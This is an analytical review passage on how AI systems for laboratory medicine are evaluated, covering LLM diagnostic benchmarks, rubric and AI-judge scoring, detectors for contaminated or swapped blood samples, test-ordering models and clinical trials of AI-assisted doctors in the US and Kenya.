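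Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, instead used 100 real full blood counts from patients with blood diseases who had just made their first visit to a university hospital in Hangzhou, China. The three models, all from 2025, also received each patient's symptoms and examination findings, the analyser's warnings and the doctor's initial suspicion. Each model had to explain the warnings, list the abnormal results, connect them, propose up to three diagnoses and advise on next steps.

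GPT-5's first diagnosis matched the final one in 93 cases, DeepSeek R1's in 92 and Grok 4's in 89. When the researchers asked again without the doctor's suspicion, the figures fell to 79, 77 and 72.

The published counts also imply that the doctor's suspicion was correct in 85 to 88 cases. Grok 4 agreed with the suspicion in 96 cases and with the final diagnosis in 89, so it must have agreed with both in at least 85, and in those cases the suspicion was correct. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the suspicion in 80 cases and was wrong about the final diagnosis in 8. Whenever the suspicion was correct, DeepSeek either agreed with it or was wrong, so the suspicion was correct in at most 88 cases.

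If the researchers judged all the matches equally strictly, the doctors' initial suspicion was right in 85 to 88 cases out of 100. The models did slightly better than the doctors when given this suspicion, and worse without it. A model that scores 93% may therefore mostly be repeating what the doctor already thought, which has no consultative value. The cases that matter most are the 12 to 15 in which the doctor's initial suspicion was wrong.

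These patients were also easier to diagnose than most. The researchers started with 449 patients, kept the 220 whose blood counts showed a characteristic pattern, and drew the 100 from those. They excluded patients with normal or only slightly abnormal counts, such as some with early lymphoma.

Four laboratory physicians graded the answers and recorded the errors. GPT-5 made 12 false statements about the analyser's warnings. For example, it recommended that staff correct the white cell count by hand, which modern analysers do automatically. Following that advice would waste time and delay the report. Grok 4 gave nine recommendations that were too general for the patient.

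Some of these faults may come from the instructions given to the models. Ye and colleagues limited answers to 500 words and forbade disclaimers so that the models would commit to a diagnosis. The British guidance asks specialists to hold back when they have too little information. Answers written under such a prompt can't show whether a model would hold back when it should.

### Checking statements against the results

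Grading by specialists is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. An old method counts how many words an answer shares with a reference text. This fails badly for medical advice, because "evidence of a B-cell deficiency" and "no evidence of a B-cell deficiency" have opposite meanings but share nearly all their words.

A better method checks each statement against the measurements. *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* (Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applied it at the Mayo Clinic to reports on flow cytometry, a test that identifies and counts types of immune cell by the molecules on their surface. Each report contains 34 results, and a pathologist writes an interpretation to help diagnose immune deficiencies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a small open model, on thousands of past reports and had it write new ones. A second AI system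 then extracted every claim about a cell type, such as "mildly decreased", and compared it with the laboratory's figures.

In the main test, the results did not support 3.4% of the model's statements (43 of 1,283), about the same as the rate for ten pathologists, 3.8% (51 of 1,355). A second model, trained on reports by two pathologists who had agreed on a common style, did worse than those two, with 3.1% of its statements unsupported compared with 1.0% of theirs.

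The model's 3.1% error rate may be too low. It comes from 42 errors in 1,350 statements, but the pathologists made only 803 statements about the same patients. If the model actually made about as many statements as they did, its error rate was closer to 5%. Some of the pathologists' unsupported statements, meanwhile, may have drawn on clinical information that was not among the results.

This method can show whether a comment describes the figures correctly, but it reveals little about whether the interpretation is useful. To assess usefulness, the researchers used a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report recommended further evaluation, and compared the model's answers with the pathologist's. A model would therefore lose marks for identifying something the pathologist had overlooked.

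One pathologist also rated 20 of the drafts for helpfulness, calling 17 perfect and the other three helpful. The pathologist found false statements in eight drafts, one of them significant, so at least five "perfect" drafts contained an error. Perhaps they were still rated perfect because the errors were easy to correct. A pathologist can correct a draft before it goes out, but a GP who receives the same text as finished advice may not notice the mistake.

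### Scoring whole consultations with rubrics

The key points in CardioBench amount to a rubric, a list of what a good answer to one case should contain or avoid. A rubric breaks the broad question "Is this good advice?" into many narrow ones, which makes scores easier to explain and reproduce. It also lets researchers count missing advice.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a large benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice. These consultations are much closer to a laboratory specialist's work than examination questions are. From 4,356 consultations, they chose 100, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients.

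The researchers then had eight LLMs suggest actions for each case, to list everything an adviser might reasonably or unreasonably recommend. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the adviser should recommend it, and 3 or less means the adviser should not. The further the rating is from the middle, the worse the harm from getting it wrong.

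A mistake that could do severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate mistake counts 8 times as much as a mild one. Suppose a case calls for three actions, and leaving out the first could do severe harm, the second moderate harm, and the third mild harm. An answer with only the first action earns 24 of 33 points, or 73%, while an answer with only the other two earns 9 points, or 27%.

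This percentage is the answer's recall. The answer's precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that the doctors considered appropriate, so bad advice lowers it. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is closer to the lower one. If neither answer above contains bad advice, both have 100% precision, and the one with fewer recommendations scores 84% while the other scores 43%.

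One case shows the difference between a strong and a harmful answer. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling or postponing the dose, involving her oncologist and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with preventive medication, a slower infusion and close monitoring. Both answers were orderly and sounded sensible, but following Gemini's would have exposed her to the drug again without a specialist's assessment.

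The models that Wu and colleagues tested gave answers that could lead to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Tools made for doctors, which search medical references before answering, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases.

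A patient would suffer the harm in these figures only if the doctor followed the answer exactly and added nothing, which doctors rarely do, so the figures are not rates of injured patients. The cases were also tidier than the original messages. For 61% of them, specialists made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details, which may have helped the models. When the researchers changed details that should have made no difference to the advice, such as the patient's past illnesses, every model did worse.

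LLMs proposed the list of actions, so it may lack advice that only an experienced specialist would think of. An answer that included such advice would then score no higher for it.

### Scores on doctors' questions in late 2026

HealthBench Professional also uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each case. It has 525 questions that doctors might ask, some of which follow several earlier messages. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models published in November, had every model answer each question eight times. The table gives scores out of 100 on different kinds of question for the ten models with the best overall results across five benchmarks.

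| Kind of question | Lowest of ten models | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 51.3 | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 47.6 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| Use of research evidence | 38.5 | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| Clinical decisions | 41.9 | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 21.0 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculations | 27.6 | 47.0 | 56.3 |

Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned less than two thirds of the available score on clinical decisions. Answers lose points for omissions and length as well as for errors, so this does not mean that a third of its decisions were wrong. The first and last rows are based on few questions, at most 32 and 34 respectively.

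All ten models scored lower on planning treatment than on assessing and diagnosing the patient. Ulutaş and Pekmezci found the same gap between diagnosis and management, although it was small and their cases were very different. Models therefore seem weaker at the part of the advice closest to the doctor's decision.

The models also had trouble gathering or clarifying information. Rubric points that tested this had the lowest median success rate of the eight kinds, at 66.1%, and seven of the ten models scored lowest on them. An answer that skips a necessary question may look more complete than one that asks it, because it goes straight to a diagnosis.

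These scores still separate good models from weaker ones, which many older tests no longer do. *InclusionMed* left out three tests of medical knowledge because the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100. It also left out the original HealthBench because models' scores were too close together.

### AI judges and long answers

When 22 models each answer 525 questions eight times, they produce 92,400 answers. That is too many for a panel of specialists to mark, so LLMs do it. In the process Wu and colleagues describe, one model extracts each recommendation from an answer and looks for it in the list of rated actions, and a second model checks the matches.

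To test this judge, three doctors did the same matching for 1,410 actions. The judge's agreement with the doctors, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, and the doctors' agreement with one another was 0.78, so the judge was about as reliable as a doctor at this task. The task is only to check whether an answer contains a given recommendation, because the doctors who wrote the ratings had already decided whether the recommendation was good.

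They roughly agreed about that too. For actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7 to 9, 95.5% of the time. But on this scale, a 7 means that omitting the action would do mild harm, and a 9 means severe harm. Wu and colleagues therefore counted harm as severe only if all three doctors did.

A judge without a detailed rubric has to decide much more for itself. In *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an LLM gives 0, 1 or 2 points to explanations that other models write for patients from photographs of medical reports. Advice on diagnosis or treatment that the report doesn't support can earn a 0, so a model could lose points for suggesting a sensible next step that a quality assessment panel would reward. Different tests may therefore favour opposite kinds of answer.

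Judges may also give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. The judge for HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's two strongest models in the comparison had the highest scores on clinical decisions, which could reflect bias or good performance. Wu and colleagues checked for such bias by using judges from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's models still scored well. That result is reassuring, but it comes from a different set of questions.

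If a rubric gives a point for each item an answer mentions, a model can raise its score by writing a longer answer that covers more items. The extra advice doesn't lower the score unless the rubric lists it as wrong. But a doctor has to read the whole answer and may miss the important advice.

In the textbook benchmark, the models' median answer lengths ranged from 620 to 780 words, at least fifteen times the limit proposed for comments in quality assessment schemes. The answers were long partly because the models had several questions to address. Gemini wrote the longest answers, but human raters did not score them highest.

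HealthBench Professional deducts points for length, which appears to lower the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon more than that of GPT-6 Astra. Before the deduction, Gemini met 74.0% of the weighted criteria for medical accuracy and 77.1% for completeness, compared with 75.6% and 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. After the deduction, Gemini scored 52.8 on clinical decisions and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6. The measures also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

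Wu and colleagues also tried a penalty for length, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. But they had asked the models to keep these answers to about 200 words, which left little excess length to penalise. The result therefore doesn't show whether a penalty would change the ranking if answers had no length limit.

Another remedy is to penalize unsupported diagnoses, so that a model gains nothing by listing many possibilities. One test in *InclusionMed* is based on 312 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An answer counts as perfect only if the main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis the model mentions.

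### What an answer leaves out

A grader can check a false statement against the facts, but to find an omission, somebody first has to list what the answer should have contained. Experts can always add one more useful precaution to that list, and every answer looks worse as it grows longer.

The grader must then decide whether the answer implies advice it doesn't state. If a model advises urgently repeating a high potassium test "before acting", most doctors would understand not to treat the patient yet. Wu and colleagues found that their judge often counted such implied advice as missing. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some models and doctors may not have treated as part of the answer. The share of severe errors due to omissions therefore depends partly on how the judge interprets answers.

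Leaving things out can also be good judgement. A specialist limited to 250 characters has to choose what to include, and a comment is better without what the doctor obviously knows. Under a rubric that requires every action, the same omission loses marks. Finding out which omissions change a decision would require a study of what doctors do with the advice.

The human and AI schemes differ greatly in how they grade advice that contributes nothing. The five-point scale for laboratory comments rates it as neutral, but in the Stanford cases it could lead to severe harm more than a third of the time. Both can be right, because a laboratory comments on many results that the doctor could handle alone, while a doctor who writes to a specialist has already admitted to needing help.

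A benchmark's score depends as much on how it combines omissions as on how it finds them. PhysicianBench, another of the tests in *InclusionMed*, tests whether models can carry out a doctor's instructions in a simulated electronic record. Each of its 100 cases has six or seven checkpoints, such as retrieving a result, reasoning about it, placing an order and documenting the work. The ten leading models passed about 86% of the checkpoints, but their median score was 50% when a case counted as a success only if the model passed every checkpoint. The checkpoint score is more relevant when a doctor will check and complete the work; otherwise, the case score is.

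At the Mayo Clinic, it was unclear what counted as an omission, because pathologists do not mention every abnormal result. Both the pathologists and the model left out some of the abnormalities in the laboratory's figures. Tavolara and colleagues therefore also did a count that included only the abnormalities the pathologists had mentioned. By that count, the model commented most reliably on abnormalities that were common in its training data and tended to omit rare ones, which doctors are least likely to recognise without help.

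## Can AI recognise an unsuitable test or an unreliable sample?

In most of these benchmarks, the tests are already chosen and the results are assumed to be reliable. Before interpreting a result, a specialist has to consider whether the test was suitable and whether the sample is reliable. Researchers have studied AI for each of these tasks separately. Software now finds many contaminated samples that laboratory staff miss, but it also raises false alarms. The evidence on choosing tests comes mostly from invented or published cases.

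### How intravenous fluid distorts results

Many hospital patients receive fluid through a line in a vein. If someone draws blood from that line, or just downstream of it, some of the fluid ends up in the sample.

*When Numbers Lie* describes a 33-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with breathlessness and heartburn. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, was 5 g/dL. It had been 11.2 a month earlier. Doctors often consider a transfusion when haemoglobin falls below 7. The laboratory reported the 5 as a critical value, with no warning about the sample. The woman's pulse and blood pressure were normal and she was not pale, but her doctors feared internal bleeding. They gave her two units of blood and put a camera into her stomach, which showed no source of bleeding. The next morning her haemoglobin was 14.1, and the nurse reported drawing the first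 sample from an intravenous line.

In the first sample, the white cell count was 46% lower than in the next morning's sample and the platelet count was 47% lower, which suggested dilution. Dilution lowers every type of cell by about the same proportion, whereas there is no reason to expect bleeding to do so.

For substances that the fluid also contains, the effect depends on the fluid. If a fraction *m* of the sample is fluid, then

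measured value = (1 − *m*) × patient's value + *m* × fluid's value.

*Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories* (Shean, Maucione and Spies) lists what the common fluids contain. The table applies the formula to samples from an invented patient, each one-tenth fluid. Haemoglobin is in g/dL and everything else in mmol/L.

| Test | True value | With saline | With lactated Ringer's | With 5% dextrose |
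|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 140 | 141 | 139 | 126 |
| Chloride | 103 | 108 | 104 | 93 |
| Potassium | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Calcium | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| Glucose | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Haemoglobin | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Dextrose is a sugar, so it produces an alarming glucose result, and a doctor who responds with insulin could kill the patient. Saline is harder to spot because it raises chloride and lowers calcium only a little, and neither change would look strange by itself. Lactated Ringer's is so similar to blood that the first five results barely change. All three fluids lower the haemoglobin to below 7.

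Shean and colleagues treat 10% fluid as roughly the point at which the error matters in routine blood chemistry. In one study they describe, samples that laboratory staff caught by reviewing results contained about 18–24% fluid on average. Delta checks also miss many cases, because some patients have no recent result for comparison and laboratories often set wide limits and check each substance separately.

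### Teaching software the pattern

A program could learn to recognise contamination from labelled examples, but nobody knows for certain which past samples were contaminated. Researchers therefore make their own examples by taking real results and applying the formula above to some of them. They label those "contaminated" and the rest "clean". Some of the "clean" labels will be wrong because nobody noticed that the original sample was contaminated.

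In *GPT-4 Underperforms Experts in Detecting IV Fluid Contamination* (2023), Spies and colleagues compared GPT-4 with eight healthcare professionals. The test used basic metabolic panels, which are sets of eight common blood chemistry results, with simulated contamination by saline or by saline containing dextrose. On the saline panels, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 57–71% for GPT-4 and 73–80% for the professionals. On the dextrose panels, GPT-4 scored 57%, while the professionals did as well as they had on the saline panels. Participants' confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

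GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews research published up to August 2026, but GPT-4 is the only language model it discusses for this task. The professionals, whose scores are less likely to be out of date, were wrong at least a fifth of the time.

Spies and colleagues then tried a method that needs no expert labels. They used more than 2.5 million panels to build a two-dimensional map on which panels with similar results lie close together. They added simulated contaminated panels and noted where these landed. A new panel that lands in the same regions may be contaminated.

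*Automating the Detection of IV Fluid Contamination Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* describes a method that flagged about 3 panels in 1,000. Experts who reviewed 100 consecutive flags judged 78 to be correct. The laboratory's usual checks had missed 58 samples, and 49 panels contained results in the critical range. But the method mainly caught heavy contamination, and it flagged only 3% of simulated samples that were 10% saline.

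The group's next system combined several models, including some trained on particular fluids. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports 86% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity on data from the institution where the group developed the system, and 100% sensitivity and 98.0% specificity on data from elsewhere.

The drop in specificity at the second institution nearly triples the false alarms, even though the second pair of figures may look better. If 1% of panels are contaminated, about 55% of the system's alarms would be correct at the first institution and about 34% at the second.

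Over a year of new samples, the system flagged 2.5% of panels, while the laboratory's own checks identified contamination in 0.1%. Experts disagreed with many of the extra flags. Shean and colleagues acknowledge that these could be false alarms or mild contamination that the experts overlooked, and that no reference standard exists to tell which.

A laboratory may not need machine learning to catch the most contaminated samples. Newbigging and colleagues wrote simple rules for each contaminating fluid. For saline, the rule looked for high chloride with a fall in total protein. In six months of use at a large hospital, 92% of the flags were correct, but the rules flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples and probably missed milder contamination.

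### Diluted blood counts and unnecessary transfusions

These studies counted contaminated samples but did not examine what doctors did with the results. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many transfusions followed from diluted blood counts at the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis.

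The model uses haemoglobin, white cell and platelet values from three consecutive blood counts in one patient, with the first and last samples drawn within 48 hours of the middle one. If the middle sample is diluted, all three values fall together and then recover. The researchers trained a separate model for each centre on counts from 2021 to 2023. In half of the sets of three, they adjusted the middle count mathematically to simulate dilution.

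At each centre, the models scored 1,000 randomly chosen sets that experts had already reviewed. A contaminated set received a higher score than a clean one about 97% of the time in Utah and 96% in St. Louis. But a laboratory also has to choose the score at which a set is flagged, and the researchers chose one at which about 80% of flagged sets were contaminated. At that threshold, the models caught only 40% of the contaminated sets in Utah and 35% in St. Louis, which corresponds to 21 of 53 and 13 of 37.

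The researchers then ran the models on every set from 2024, and the models flagged 2,208 in Utah (2.0%) and 7,559 in St. Louis (2.3%). These percentages include only the sets that the models flagged, but the researchers conclude from them that contamination affects about 2% of inpatient sets. In the reviewed samples, where the models missed most of the contamination, the experts put the share at 5.3% and 3.7%. The laboratories had reported all 9,767 flagged counts as numbers, without an interpretative comment.

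Nobody asked the doctors why they had ordered each transfusion, so the researchers used a proxy. They called a transfusion "potentially unnecessary" if it met three conditions:

- The model flagged the count before the transfusion as contaminated.
- Haemoglobin after the transfusion was above 8 g/dL.
- Haemoglobin after the transfusion was higher than in both earlier counts.

Suppose a patient's haemoglobin is 8.4 g/dL, but a diluted sample gives 6.8. The doctor transfuses one unit, which typically adds about 1 g/dL, and the next count is 9.4. This transfusion meets the last two conditions. If bleeding had lowered the haemoglobin to 6.8, the next count would have been about 7.8, and the transfusion would not have counted as unnecessary.

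In 2024, 686 transfusions in Utah and 1,690 in St. Louis met all three conditions. They made up 9% of the Utah transfusions and 6% of the St. Louis transfusions for which the researchers had a full set of counts. Together, the 2,376 transfusions were about 4% of all those the researchers extracted from the records.

To check the proxy, the researchers compared it with experts' reading of patients' charts. The experts agreed that 158 of 165 transfusions (96%) were potentially unnecessary. This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers had developed the three conditions on the same set of transfusions.

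The 165 also seem to be a favourable selection. The paper's other percentages imply that the models flagged 305 of the 2,000 reviewed transfusions and that the experts saw contamination in exactly 165 of those. The check therefore appears to leave out the other 140, in which the experts thought the sample was clean. The other two conditions would have excluded some of these, but the paper doesn't report how many. Some of the 2,376 transfusions were probably justified.

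The total may still be roughly right. In an earlier study by the same group, experts read the charts for 1,000 transfusions and judged about 8% potentially unnecessary. There is also some independent evidence of the contamination. When a blood count from St. Louis appeared to contain at least 10% fluid, 82% of the metabolic panels drawn from the same patients at the same time showed signs of contamination.

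Reactions follow about 1 or 2 in 1,000 red cell transfusions, so 2,376 unnecessary transfusions would cause roughly two to five reactions, most of them probably mild. At a median price of $210 a unit, the blood would cost about $500,000.

These models could not have prevented any of the transfusions, because they need the next count, which staff take afterwards. Maucione and colleagues propose that hospitals use them to measure the problem and see whether better training reduces it. A warning before the transfusion would have to rely on the first two counts, which is harder because the blood of a patient who has just received a lot of fluid is actually diluted.

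### Swapped samples and false alarms

A good blood sample can also come from the wrong patient. Suppose a woman's red cells have an average volume of 91 femtolitres on Monday, and a tube labelled with her name gives 78 on Wednesday. This average differs between people but usually changes slowly in one person, so a delta check, which compares a patient's new result with the previous one, would flag the change. If the blood had instead come from a patient whose average was 90, the check would not flag the error.

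A hypothetical delta check catches 80% of swapped samples and falsely flags 1% of the others. The table shows its results for 100,000 samples at different rates of swapping.

| Samples swapped | Swaps caught | Swaps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Accuracy of an alarm that never sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 400 | 100 | 995 | 29% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7.4% | 99.9% |
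| 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.99% |

If 1 sample in 2,000 is swapped, staff have to investigate 26 alarms to find one real swap. The delta check classifies about 99.0% of all samples correctly. An alarm that never sounded would classify 99.95% correctly, so it would score higher on overall accuracy despite detecting no swaps.

The true rate of sample swaps is uncertain. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 but consider it too low because many swaps go unreported. They also cite an estimate of 4.3 in 1,000 that includes undetected swaps.

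Researchers trained a model on blood counts from a German hospital. They created swaps by exchanging results between patients who were on the same ward within the same 24 hours. This is more realistic than random swaps because patients on one ward often have similar illnesses and similar blood counts.

About half of the pairs of results in their data were swapped, and about 94% of the model's alarms were correct. The researchers calculated that if only 1 sample in 200 were swapped and the model had to catch 80% of the swaps, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct. At a swap rate of 1 in 2,000, that figure would fall to about 2%.

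A laboratory can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed swaps. When Sürmeli and colleagues required the model to catch only half of the swaps, the share of alarms that were correct doubled to about 34%. The choice of threshold mattered even more in a study of mostly child patients by Graham and colleagues, which Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe. With swaps set to be rare, this share ranged from 1% to 67%.

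Whether a low share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on the follow-up each alarm requires. Glancing at earlier results takes a minute, while a new blood draw disturbs the patient and delays treatment. Sürmeli and colleagues think their model's false alarms may be too frequent for routine use, since staff may start to ignore the real ones. They describe another group that limited the work by retesting only the five most suspicious samples each week.

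Those researchers checked the blood group, which can prove a swap but cannot rule one out, because the two patients may have the same group. Often the earlier sample is no longer available for comparison. These two problems make it hard to measure how well any detector works outside a simulation.

Tests with planted errors can be misleading for the same reason. Şişman and colleagues evaluated a robot that sorts blood tubes and looks for faulty ones. It was 99.98% accurate over 5,000 trials and caught every planted error. But the researchers ran the same 1,000 tubes five times and chose seven kinds of situation in advance. The result therefore doesn't show how the robot would handle unexpected faults or how many of its alarms would be real on an ordinary day.

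ARUP Laboratories already uses detectors for both intravenous fluid and swapped samples in clinical practice, according to Albert (2025) in CAP TODAY. Albert doesn't report how often the alarms are correct or how staff respond to them.

### Choosing the test

ARUP also uses AI to choose tests. In flow cytometry, the laboratory used to run a standard set of tubes and send the results to a pathologist, who often asked for more tubes, which added a day. A model now predicts which extra tubes will be needed, so staff can run them before the pathologist reviews the case.

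The model should shorten turnaround time if its predictions are good, though Albert gives no figures. Comparing the predictions with pathologists' usual requests would show how well the model anticipates a specialist's requests, but not whether the extra tubes improved the diagnosis or whether a different test would have been better.

Choosing tests for a patient who has just described symptoms is a more open problem. Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders*, gave GPT-4o 15 invented cases from general practice and emergency care, with a Belgian hospital's menu of 1,259 tests to order from. Panels of three doctors and a laboratory specialist agreed on which tests were essential, useful but not critical, or unnecessary.

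Between 68% and 82% of the tests GPT-4o recommended were on the panels' lists, depending on the instructions and the type of test. But it recommended only 41–51% of the tests the panels wanted. Ordering too few tests was therefore a bigger problem than ordering too many.

Zayed and colleagues did not rely on overall accuracy because it would have hidden this. If a patient needs 20 of the 1,259 tests, a model that orders none is right about the other 1,239 and scores 98.4%.

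GPT-4o gave fairly consistent answers. When the researchers repeated a case, two of its lists of tests shared on average 62–67% of the tests that appeared on either one. The experts' first lists, made before they discussed the cases, shared only 41%. A consistent model can still be wrong, since it can leave out the same test every time. But because the experts disagreed with each other, some of the model's choices that were counted as errors were probably ones that a competent doctor might also have made.

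The study is also limited because GPT-4o wrote the cases it was tested on, and newer models have since replaced it. The model sometimes recommended tests that the hospital didn't offer or gave the wrong code. The researchers corrected what they could before scoring, but a doctor using the model directly would have had to deal with those mistakes.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad argue that agreement with experts is not enough to evaluate such advice. They want studies to count unnecessary tests, recommendations that doctors reject, and delayed diagnoses. Delvaux and colleagues measured missed and delayed diagnoses in real patients in a Belgian trial of test-ordering software, but that software suggested fixed sets of tests from guidelines. An LLM would need a similar trial, because it can suggest tests that no guideline writer has reviewed for that situation.

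Microsoft researchers tested a longer series of choices in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case reveals only the information requested. Each test adds its estimated price to the total cost of the case.

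Microsoft's system has one language model play several doctors who debate what to do next, including one who watches the cost. Using OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced general doctors averaged 20%. Its tests cost about 20% less than the doctors' and 70% less than those o3 ordered on its own. The comparison with o3 alone is the most informative about test choice, because both used the same model.

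The comparison with doctors is less fair, because they had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, on cases that the journal had published because they were unusual. In practice, a general doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

Charging for every test is still an improvement on supplying all the results at the start, because a player who orders everything pays for it. But every patient in the game has a serious or unusual disease, so the score cannot show whether a system would order needless tests for the many patients who have nothing serious. If a player orders a test that the original case did not include, the language model makes up a result that fits the diagnosis, so the player never has to consider whether a surprising result came from a bad sample.

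## Does AI advice improve the decisions of the people who receive it?

In Microsoft's exercise, the AI system made every choice itself. A doctor or patient who receives AI advice may misunderstand it, ignore it or follow it when it is wrong, so researchers also have to test the person and the AI together. In clinic trials, AI advice has improved clinicians' notes more reliably than their patients' health. In a large British experiment, members of the public who used AI did no better than those who relied on their usual sources, and did worse on one measure.

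### Doctors working on written cases

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through difficult cases, based on real patients, with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use search engines and reference works. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

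The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This doesn't prove that the doctors ignored good advice. The 92% comes from only three runs through six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own. The scoring also gave points for each relevant finding a participant wrote down, which probably favours a model that fills in every box over a doctor with an hour for six cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that nobody tested these explanations.

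GPT-4 helped more in a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage the patients in five written cases. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Part of the gain may come from the extra time. The review also warns against concluding that AI helps more with management than with diagnosis, because the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring.

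Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in April 2026. They gave 101 American generalists cases from the team's Stanford benchmark of requests for specialist advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

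Many doctors made little use of the help. Only 72 of the 101 sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and those who did averaged 1.8 per case. They often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's answers to them, so the plans and the answers each included good points that the other lacked. But the rubric rewards complete lists, and a doctor may have left out some of the advice because it seemed too obvious to write down.

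### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow light means the clinician can choose to open advice. A red light warns of a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

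*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. There were about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with it and 35 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

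A team that included independent researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as patients returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

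Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment could reverse the result because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the control patients, while another supplied 2% of the AI patients and 13% of the control patients. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

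The adjusted result was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that AI prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Expert reviewers saw a clearer improvement in the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, and for the treatment plan, were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But clinicians could copy AI Consult's text into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the decisions. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. However, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, more than the 4 cents it cost to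 run the model.

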